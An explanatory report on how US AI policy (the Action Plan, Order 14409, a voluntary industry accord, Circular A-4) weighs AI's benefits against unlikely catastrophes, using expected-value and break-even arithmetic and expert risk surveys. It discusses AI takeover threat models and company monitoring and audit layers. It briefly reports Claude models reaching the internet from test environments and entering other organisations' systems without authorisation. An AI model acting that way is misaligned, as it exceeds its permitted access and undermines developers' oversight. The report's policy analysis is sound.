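# How National AI Strategies Weigh Benefits Against Unlikely Catastrophes

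## What balancing means, and why unlikely catastrophes strain it

A national AI strategy is a government's official statement of its aims for artificial intelligence (AI) and how it will pursue them, together with the orders, guidelines and laws that carry it out. A typical strategy covers spending on research, computing power and training; plans for using AI in public services; and some rules for the companies that build or sell it. Most governments describe this as a trade-off and say they will balance the growth and better services they expect from AI against its risks.

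Balancing benefits against risks makes sense for ordinary harms. If a hiring program turns away good candidates, officials can count the complaints, compare them with the savings and change the rules. Balancing is much harder to define when the harm has never happened and many people think it improbable, but it could kill millions or leave humanity unable to recover. A government that misjudges that comparison may be unable to correct its mistake. Whether talk of trade-offs leads governments to give such outcomes too little weight depends on what they mean by balance, how probable the outcomes are, and what counts as "too little."

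### Five meanings of balance

In its weakest sense, balancing means naming two goals together, as when a minister promises to promote innovation and manage risk without specifying how much growth to give up for more safety. Nobody could break such a promise, and it doesn't help an official who must choose between growth and safety.

A default rule settles who must prove what when evidence is missing. One default allows a company to release a new AI model unless a regulator shows that it is dangerous, while the opposite default makes the company wait until it has shown that the model is safe. If nobody can show either, the same model with the same evidence can be released in a country with the first default but not in a country with the second. Evidence about unprecedented disasters is nearly always missing, so the default can decide the matter before anyone has weighed the benefits and risks.

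Balance can also mean duties that rise with risk. Legislators sort AI systems into tiers, with heavier obligations for higher tiers, so the maker of a spam filter has almost no duties while the maker of a diagnostic system has many. The weighing happens once, when the drafters set the tiers. How they combine probability with severity matters a great deal, because a very rare and very large harm can end up in the same tier as a common and modest one, or in no tier at all.

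In a numerical cost-benefit test, analysts estimate a measure's gains and losses in money, multiply the uncertain ones by their probability and recommend the measure if the total is positive. This gives an unlikely disaster an explicit weight that anyone can check and dispute. But analysts need a probability and a value for the loss, and those who have neither often leave the disaster out, which has the same effect on the total as entering zero.

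The last meaning is a risk limit, a maximum acceptable probability for a given harm that no benefit can justify exceeding. If a government tolerates no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of some disaster, a system that exceeds the limit stays off the market however profitable it would be. This is a refusal to balance for one class of outcomes, though benefits and risks are still weighed as usual below the limit.

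Governments mix these freely, and a minister who speaks of balance seldom specifies which one is in force.

### Expected value and the vocabulary of extreme risk

The cost-benefit test rests on expected value, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here each *v* is the value of an outcome, negative for a loss, and each *p* is its probability. Suppose an AI programme has a 99% chance of yielding $100 billion and a 1% chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion. Its expected value is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 20,000, or minus $101 billion, so the government should drop it. If the chance of disaster is instead 0.1%, the expected value is 99.9 − 20, or plus $79.9 billion, and the government should go ahead. The expected value changes sign at a disaster probability of about 0.5%. The decision therefore depends on the difference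 between one chance in a hundred and one in a thousand. Few people have any feel for that difference, and there is no record to correct them when the event is unprecedented.

The same arithmetic can be applied to lives. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considers a research effort that takes 0.1% off the probability that AI causes human extinction, and estimates that it would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Yet in all likelihood the effort would make no difference to whether humanity survives. An elected government that funded it would then have no visible result to point to, whereas people would have seen the factory or hospital system it gave up.

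Tail risk is the risk of an extreme outcome that people judge to be unlikely. The name refers to the thin ends of a probability curve. In some distributions the tail is "fat", meaning that outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme, which makes averages unreliable. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, but there is no agreed threshold. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic only if the harm would reach roughly a tenth of the world's population.

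Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world dictatorship that could never be removed would qualify even if everyone survived its rise. Existential catastrophes differ from other disasters because they are irreversible, meaning that they are impossible or prohibitively difficult to undo. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, but Europe recovered. After an existential catastrophe, as Grey and Segerie point out, nobody is in a position to learn from the mistake and build better safeguards. Less severe harms can also be irreversible, and Chin notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists difficulty of reversal as one of the features of a systemic risk.

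### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so the available figures come from asking people. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds, using the Delphi method. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks, on average, at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Assuming cost-effective precautions, that average fell to 12%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

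The definition explains much of this. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. A single very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They describe their averages as summaries of belief and warn against reading the 18 results as a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because the disasters would probably be correlated. Even so, they argue that many frameworks for governing risk would class a 10% chance over five years as intolerable.

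A far higher bar applies in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey of the institute's standing panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panellists gave the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They answered for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

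| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the two later figures are five times as high, and the figure for 2030 is about twelve times as high. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said this was because faster progress leaves politics and society less time to adapt. The median expert also saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Saeri and colleagues set their threshold for catastrophe at $100 billion of damage, while the Forecasting Research Institute classes the event as a smaller-scale harm. Estimates of the "probability of AI catastrophe" therefore depend heavily on the threshold and are hard to interpret without it.

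Some of the people who know the technology best give much higher figures. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He defined a takeover as a world in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", with people as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military (quoted in full in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thought many people would quite likely die during the takeover or soon after it.

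A week later, Christiano described the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He gave this estimate in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, where he also gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI able to overthrow the government exists within a year. Christiano had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke as a private citizen. One of his reasons was that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results came after the institute's survey and bear on which row of the table applies. Even under rapid progress, however, the panel's figure for 2030 is a tenth of Christiano's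 one-year figure, although the two do not measure quite the same thing, because a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity.

Researchers other than Christiano also give high estimates. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The economist Tim Harford (2026), who cites Hubinger's figure in *The problem with P(doom)*, is skeptical of such estimates and suggests that people who find the question too tangled make up a number. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls AI extinction a story that the industry has imposed on the public. Ball's criticism has some force against estimates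 from company staff, but much less against those from generalist forecasters with no stake in AI, who also put the risk above zero.

Grey and Segerie list estimates by named individuals that range from under 0.01%, given by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%. Estimates within expert panels vary less, but panel members still disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers an earlier round of the institute's panel, found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. The heads of AI companies were then predicting imminent superintelligence, and most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of that.

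Experts and forecasters disagreed about these probabilities before the current models existed. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, and 89 experts spent months on such risks. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the specialists put it at 12%. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces. Three other wordings produced similar answers, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This shows that the respondents were consistent, but not whether they had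 good grounds. A government that trusted every respondent equally would have to use the mean in its expected-value sum, which would give catastrophe three times the weight that the median would.

Debate does little to reduce disagreement about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a structured debate in 2023 among 22 forecasters, half chosen for their concern and half for their scepticism. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and the debate narrowed the gap by about one percentage point. The groups were closer on a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%, which suggests that a good part of the dispute is about how soon such harms would happen.

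Estimates also depend on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an average estimate of 50.5% before a Harvard event on the subject, among people who had chosen to attend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of respondents to a forecasting survey, which attracted many junior AI professionals, gave more than a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The median respondent predicted results well on most of the near-term benchmarks of AI research ability, but this is weak evidence of skill at forecasting such outcomes.

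So the claim that AI catastrophe has a low probability is contested. An official who calls it unlikely is siding with the sceptics, or relying on the slow-progress row of the table, and should give the public a reason. The worry extends beyond a fringe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping work on the most capable models.

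### Three standards for "too little"

Anyone who claims that a government gave too little weight to catastrophe needs a rule for how much weight it should have given. Three rules are in common use, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same decision.

Expected value is the least demanding standard. The imaginary programme described earlier has a 0.1% chance of a $20 trillion disaster. If a safeguard would halve that chance, it is worth $10 billion in expectation. By this standard, a government that refuses to pay $5 billion for the safeguard gives catastrophe too little weight, and one that pays $15 billion gives it too much, because the money would have done more good elsewhere.

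A risk-averse rule gives bad outcomes more weight than their average effect would justify. Householders follow one when they buy fire insurance, which on average costs them more than it pays out. If the government counts catastrophic losses double, the safeguard is worth $20 billion, and refusing to buy it for $15 billion underweights catastrophe. The choice of multiplier reflects how much a society minds disaster rather than any fact about AI, so two governments with the same evidence can reasonably choose differently.

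The remaining standard concerns irreversible harm. Suppose two disasters are each estimated to cost $20 trillion, but one is followed by recovery and a chance to write better rules, while the other is permanent. The two rules above treat them alike. A rule on irreversible harm calls for extra caution about the permanent one, such as accepting a delay while research continues, because keeping a choice open has value in itself (option value). A single comparison of benefits with risks misses this value, though an expected-value calculation that included every later decision would capture part of it.

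All three depend on the disputed probabilities. A safeguard that halves the chance of disaster is worth $10 billion in expectation if that chance is 0.1%, and $1 trillion if it is 10%. In the second case, hardly any precaution would look expensive.

### Five questions for a strategy

Few strategies contain a calculation that anyone could check against these standards. But governments do reveal how they handle extreme outcomes, and readers can identify their approach by asking five questions. The same questions apply to a government's general methods of assessing risk, such as a national risk register or a cost-benefit analysis manual, because a danger missing from the AI strategy may appear there.

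1. Does it name a catastrophe? Bias, fraud and job losses are real harms, but a list of them gives officials no mandate to prepare for mass deaths or a loss of human control.
2. Does it estimate probability and severity? The two need separate estimates. A single label such as "high risk" can stand for a frequent nuisance or a remote disaster.
3. Does it treat irreversible harm separately? If it does not, a permanent loss competes on equal terms with one that a country could repair in a decade.
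4. Who bears the burden of proof? This is the default rule again, and it matters most where the evidence is thinnest.
5. What would trigger a halt? An answer needs an observable event, such as a failed safety test, and an authority with the power to act on it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as restricting a first release because both models were already on the market.

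## United States: speed first, with voluntary security tests

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI models ten days before the suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order lets companies choose whether to show the government their most capable models some weeks before release. It has no provision for suspending a model.

Much of American AI policy consists of executive orders, which are the President's instructions to federal agencies, because Congress has not passed a general AI law. The strategy starts with the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Order 14409, on the hacking abilities of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), followed in June 2026. In September 2026 Trump renamed the technology by executive order and, on the same day, signed a safety accord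 with six companies. Circular A-4, the federal manual for weighing a regulation's costs against its benefits, includes methods for putting a monetary value on an unlikely disaster, but nobody had to apply them to any of these documents.

### Losing the race as the main danger

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance", and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The introduction, signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio as advisers on science, AI and national security, calls the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose" and compares the competition to the space race.

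Officials ordinarily weigh the protection a safety rule offers against the growth it would sacrifice. If countries are racing to lead in AI, officials must also consider that the rule could slow development and let a rival such as China take the lead, which makes the rule itself a threat to national security. The White House does not estimate how much harm a rival's victory would do, or how much any particular rule would raise the odds of one. Even so, the plan mentions this loss in its first lines. It covers harms from AI itself in two sentences near the end of the introduction, where the White House promises to prevent misuse and theft and to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks".

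The plan covers the gravest harms in its last two pages of policy, under the heading of national security. The White House warns that the most powerful systems may soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It assigns the testing for these risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that replaced the US AI Safety Institute, where Christiano had worked. CAISI is to evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers and look for backdoors in foreign ones. The tests are partly meant to provide intelligence. Because American companies are ahead, dangers found in their models indicate what adversaries will soon have. The plan doesn't say what test result would count as a failure, and it gives CAISI no power to delay a release.

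On the first of the five questions, whether the strategy names a catastrophe, the answer is partly yes. The strategy names weapons capable of mass killing, but not loss of human control over AI, the outcome that Christiano fears. The White House comes close to naming it in a passage on research, where it concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given answer. It proposes a research programme on interpreting and controlling AI systems, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The stated reason is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, but the same research could also help if unpredictability turned out to be a danger in itself.

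The plan is much firmer on biological weapons. It would require any institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the White House asks for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Officials proposed this precaution against a rare catastrophe without first establishing how likely the catastrophe was. The requirement would apply to laboratories but not to AI developers.

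The plan does not treat irreversible harm separately. This omission matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Once thousands of people hold copies, no agency can recall them, so publishing a dangerous model is nearly irreversible. The White House describes the advantages of such models for start-ups, researchers and American influence abroad, and leaves the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan mentions balancing only once, in a call to "appropriately balance the dissemination of cutting-edge AI technologies with national security concerns".

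### Who has to prove what

The plan puts the burden of proof on supporters of regulation. Agencies must find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, the Federal Trade Commission must reconsider past orders that "unduly burden" it, and states with burdensome AI laws may lose federal funding. The plan has no matching requirement that agencies look for dangers existing rules don't cover.

The December 2025 order extended this default to the states. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump accuses his predecessor of an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and presents American leadership in AI as a source of security and dominance. He wants "a minimally burdensome national policy framework", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”*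 (2025). Under this framework, one federal standard would override conflicting state laws. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*, the standard should protect children, respect copyright, prevent censorship and include measures to keep communities safe. Those safety measures could cover catastrophes, but nothing in the summary suggests that they would.

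A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order puts financial pressure on states. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* describes a review to identify state laws that force models to alter truthful answers, and limits on federal funds, including broadband grants, for states that do not comply. The argument for a single standard is reasonable, since following fifty sets of rules costs more than following one, but the benefit to the country depends on what the standard contains. If Washington overrides a state's rule on catastrophic risk without replacing it, companies save the cost of compliance and the public loses whatever protection the rule gave. The order's stated purpose includes the savings for companies but not the loss of protection.

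### Order 14409, step by step

By the spring of 2026, the administration had a concrete reason to examine models before their release. Anthropic's Mythos had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, which Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) gives as background to the new policy. Trump planned to sign a first version of the order on 21 May, with technology executives present. It would have asked developers for 90 days of access before release.

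Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start (The Washington Times, 2026). "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to do anything that might get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the retreat to industry complaints of overregulation. Trump signed a new version without ceremony on 2 June. LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, finds it almost identical to the first except for one significant change, the cut from 90 days to 30. The administration scaled back even an optional test once the President saw it as a threat to the American lead.

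Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the testing. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had to develop a classified process for measuring "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

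The order's definition counts only hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers. This is narrower than the Action Plan, in which the White House had named biological and chemical weapons alongside cyberattacks and made CAISI the lead tester. The order doesn't mention CAISI, though the lead agencies consult its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, among others.

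The threshold also doesn't address the second of the five questions, on probability and severity. A benchmark measures what a model can do, but the order doesn't call on officials to estimate, in public or in secret, how likely someone is to misuse the model or how many people would suffer. There are reasons to keep the hacking benchmark secret, since publishing it would guide attackers and help companies train for the test. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that secrecy also lets the government widen or narrow its review without telling or consulting anyone.

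Next, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can ask whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The company can also help choose those partners, which might be power grid operators or banks. Because this limited release comes before the public one, critical industries may also get time to repair their systems. But the order doesn't specify what happens if government testers find something alarming, so they can warn the company, which can still release the model.

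Trump wrote in the section's last clause that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is the plainest statement of the default of free release. The clause limits what officials may infer from this section, but it doesn't ban licensing. Congress can still create a licence, and the government keeps whatever powers it has under other laws. The suspension of the two Anthropic models had to rest on one of those other powers.

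Most of the order's firm duties concern defence. Agencies had 30 days to start hardening military and civilian networks, and to form a clearinghouse where government and industry find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help with AI-enabled security tools, and prosecutors should prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. These measures reduce the damage a dangerous model could do, though they do not make such a model less likely, and they are useful even if the forecasts about AI prove wrong.

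Judgements of the order depend on what it is compared with. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment, and describes significant institutions taking shape even though the order is voluntary. Axios stressed that it compels no company to share anything and lets the White House postpone deciding on stricter rules. Both are right, because in June 2026 the government gained a place to test models without any assurance that developers would submit them.

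The framework followed in early August, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller AI labs were unhappy about this. Without seeing the rules, a small company can't tell whether they cover its next model, and citizens can't find out how much danger the government is prepared to accept.

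### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order changed almost nothing for risk policy. The legal definition stayed the same, although Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

The accord that Trump signed the same day has more substance. The other signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and watches for cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring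 works, and an outside auditor checks again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems reported.

This covers much more than the June order. It again includes biological and chemical risks, and for the first time in this series it treats the model's own behaviour as a hazard. It says companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. That provision reflects recent incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own.

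The accord is weaker than an ordinary regulation, though, because it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that he planned a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", and that the text leaves open turning the four steps into law later. Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. An auditor who finds a fault reports to the company's own board, which could overrule the finding and lose only some reputation. Corporate finance uses the same layers of oversight, and they catch a good deal, but there the law backs the auditor and investors can sue.

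The last of the five questions is what would trigger a halt. The Action Plan and Order 14409 specify no such event, and the accord's remedy for a fault is to fix it. The government did intervene in June, so it evidently has some power to stop access to a model and is willing to use it, but it has published no rule for when it would do so. Developers therefore can't know in advance which findings would lead to a suspension, and outsiders can't tell whether the same finding would lead to the same decision again.

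### How the government normally weighs costs and benefits

Circular A-4 sets out how federal agencies should analyze ordinary regulations. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews what agencies propose. OMB's *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4, “Regulatory Analysis”* (2023) explains that the circular guides the analysis agencies must do under Executive Order 12866, a 1993 order on regulatory review. The 2023 revision replaced a 2003 version, and the two differ on points that matter a great deal for rare disasters.

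The 2003 text has no special procedure for catastrophes. Analysts treat a small chance of an enormous loss like any other uncertain effect and enter its expected value. Agencies should in general assume that society is risk-neutral, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion, and they must explain any other assumption. The 2023 revision gave agencies more freedom to account for risk aversion.

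The versions also differ in which people the main total covers. The 2003 text focuses on American citizens and residents and reports effects abroad separately. The revision allowed agencies to include effects on the rest of the world in the main total in some circumstances. The difference hardly matters for a rule on car brakes. But a pandemic or an AI takeover would not stop at the border, so leaving out effects abroad removes more than nine-tenths of the possible deaths from the main total.

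Discounting gives future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. The 2003 text prescribes two rates, 3% and 7% a year, and allows a lower one when effects fall on later generations. The revision set a single rate of 2%, with lower rates for the distant future. Damage of $100 thirty years from now counts as $13 today at 7% and $55 at 2%.

The revision left the older advice on delay largely unchanged. An agency that lacks data can consider waiting, and weigh what it would learn against what would be lost by waiting. This recognises option value, but postponing a rule preserves the agency's own options while companies go on releasing models, some of which nobody can recall. When companies are free to release models by default, waiting to regulate is therefore the less cautious choice about AI.

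The 2003 version of Circular A-4 appears to be in force. Executive Order 14192, a deregulation order of January 2025 that the White House cites in the Action Plan, directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the older text. CPAC, a conservative advocacy group, welcomed the revocation and argued that the revision had made rules easier to impose and harder to oppose. In April 2025 the director of OMB also revoked the 2023 text of a related manual on federal spending and reinstated the 1992 text (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Trump had also revoked the Biden order on regulatory review under which OMB updated Circular A-4. The Economic Policy Institute regrets that revocation in *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, and counts the updated circular among several improvements that followed from the Biden order.

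### A break-even example

Break-even analysis avoids part of the dispute over probabilities. Analysts calculate how much a measure would have to reduce risk to justify its cost, without estimating how much it actually would. Then they ask whether a reduction that large is plausible.

Suppose a safety rule for frontier models costs $2 billion a year, and the catastrophe it guards against would kill a million Americans. Agencies put a price on preventing a death, the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. At $10 million each, a million deaths come to $10 trillion. The rule breaks even when the cut in annual probability, multiplied by the loss, equals the cost:

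cut in probability = $2 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.0002

The rule's expected benefits exceed its costs if it lowers the annual chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000.

Whether the rule can do so depends on the initial risk. If the annual chance is 1%, the rule needs to remove only a fiftieth of it, and a modest testing requirement might well do that. If the chance is 0.1%, the rule has to remove a fifth. At 0.02% it has to remove all of the risk, and below that even removing all of it would not be enough. Experts still disagree about how large the risk is, but officials now know which disagreements affect the decision. For example, two people who put the annual risk at 1% and at 5% can both support the rule.

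The larger the catastrophe, the less a rule has to reduce its probability to break even. The lowest estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a 0.08% chance by 2030 that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, or about 0.018% a year over four and a half years. If Americans died in the same proportion, the roughly 34 million deaths would count as a loss of $340 trillion. The rule would then break even if it cut the annual probability by about 1 in 170,000, which is only about a thirtieth of that estimated risk. The value of a statistical life was never meant for sums more than ten times the size of the American economy, so the result is more a rough indication than a precise valuation. Still, it suggests that a low probability of catastrophe is not enough reason to reject an inexpensive rule.

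The same arithmetic applies to the choice between the two versions of the circular. If analysts count the loss double to reflect risk aversion, as the 2023 text might have allowed, the reduction in risk needed to justify the cost in the original example falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. Discounting matters when the disaster is further off. The table shows how many percentage points a single payment of $2 billion today would have to take off the chance of the million-death catastrophe if the catastrophe would strike in 5, 30 or 100 years.

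| Discount rate | In 5 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (2003 text) | 0.028 | 0.15 | 17 |
| 3% (2003 text) | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.38 |
| 2% (2023 text) | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.14 |

The 7% rate makes precautions against a disaster a century away look almost impossible to justify, but the choice of rate makes little difference for a disaster within five years. Much of the recent alarm about AI concerns the next few years, so the discount rates in the restored 2003 text matter less for AI than the text's assumption of risk neutrality and its focus on American victims. The rates still matter for a permanent loss such as extinction, because most of what people stand to lose lies far in the future.

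Critics fairly object that almost any precaution passes such a calculation if the imagined disaster is large enough. A trillion-dollar loss, for example, could be used to justify a $2 billion programme against an invented danger. But analysts must also explain how the measure would lower the risk, and count the ways it could raise other risks, such as losing the AI lead. Suppose that loss would also cost the country $10 trillion, and that the rule raises its yearly chance by 1 in 1,000. That adds $10 billion to the rule's expected cost, so the rule must now cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.12 percentage points, six times as much as before. The administration's argument against safety rules could therefore be correct, but the White House has never published the two numbers it depends on: the cost of losing the lead and how much the rules would raise the chance of losing it.

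### Whether anyone ran the test

Nobody published a calculation like this for the Action Plan or the orders, and no rule required one. Circular A-4 applies when an agency writes a regulation with large economic effects. The Action Plan is a strategy document, the orders instruct the government's own staff, and companies joined the accord voluntarily. The change from 90 days of access to 30 would have suited such a calculation. If the extra 60 days had cost developers and their customers, say, $5 billion a year in delayed releases, the longer window would have been worthwhile if it cut the annual chance of the million-death disaster by at least 1 in 2,000. Officials might still have chosen 30 days after seeing that figure.

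The exemption is lawful and ordinary, but it favors voluntary testing. An agency that wanted to make pre-release testing compulsory would have to show that the benefits justified the costs, while an administration can leave testing voluntary without any such analysis, even though that decision also has expected costs if the risk is real. Order 14192 also requires agencies to identify ten regulations to repeal for each new one, and to offset the new costs with savings from repeals. A $2 billion safety rule that comfortably passed the break-even test could still fail because there weren't enough old rules to repeal. Regulations with a national security function are exempt from these requirements, which gives officials who worry about AI catastrophes another reason to describe them as a matter of national security.

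### The case for speed, and the replies

In the Action Plan, the White House expects AI to bring new medicines, materials and sources of energy, and compares the coming change to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance happening together. Each year of delay would postpone these benefits. The White House also argues that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", because rules written before anyone understands the technology are likely to be bad and hard to repeal. Vance adds that onerous regulation would protect the companies already on top and "mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations".

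Speed is also supposed to bring safety. In Order 14409, Trump promises that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly" against any threat. This is a serious argument for cyberattacks, because a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it, and a country that slowed its own developers might have weaker tools for defending itself against foreign attackers. The argument is weaker for biology, because nobody can update people's immunity overnight the way a developer can patch software, and the White House itself relies on controlling access to materials in that field. The argument doesn't apply to loss of control, because releasing models faster is no defence against a model that escapes its developers' supervision.

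Trump's remark in May about leading China has another weakness. A country that is ahead can use some of its lead for tests, as 90 days of access would have done, even if a country that is behind can say it has no time for them. Trump did not argue that the lead was so short that a couple of months' delay would erase it, or so valuable that no risk could justify giving up even a day of it, and his reasoning holds only if one of these is true.

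Those who find the provisions adequate, or nearly so, tend to see them as parts of a system that is still being built. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the administration as governing AI through cybersecurity, procurement and national security policy instead of a separate regulatory regime. On that view, CAISI's evaluations, the NSA's benchmark and the accord's audits build the expertise that any later law would need. In 2025, Anthropic welcomed the Action Plan's support for testing and interpretability research, but also asked that frontier developers be legally required to publish how they test for serious dangers.

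That request concerns what critics find missing from all of these documents. Every protection against a catastrophic model depends on the consent of the company that built it, and that consent is least reliable when a release is worth the most. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it although he had been calling for a slowdown. He told reporters at the White House that the technology "has very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing those risks "is still under discussion".

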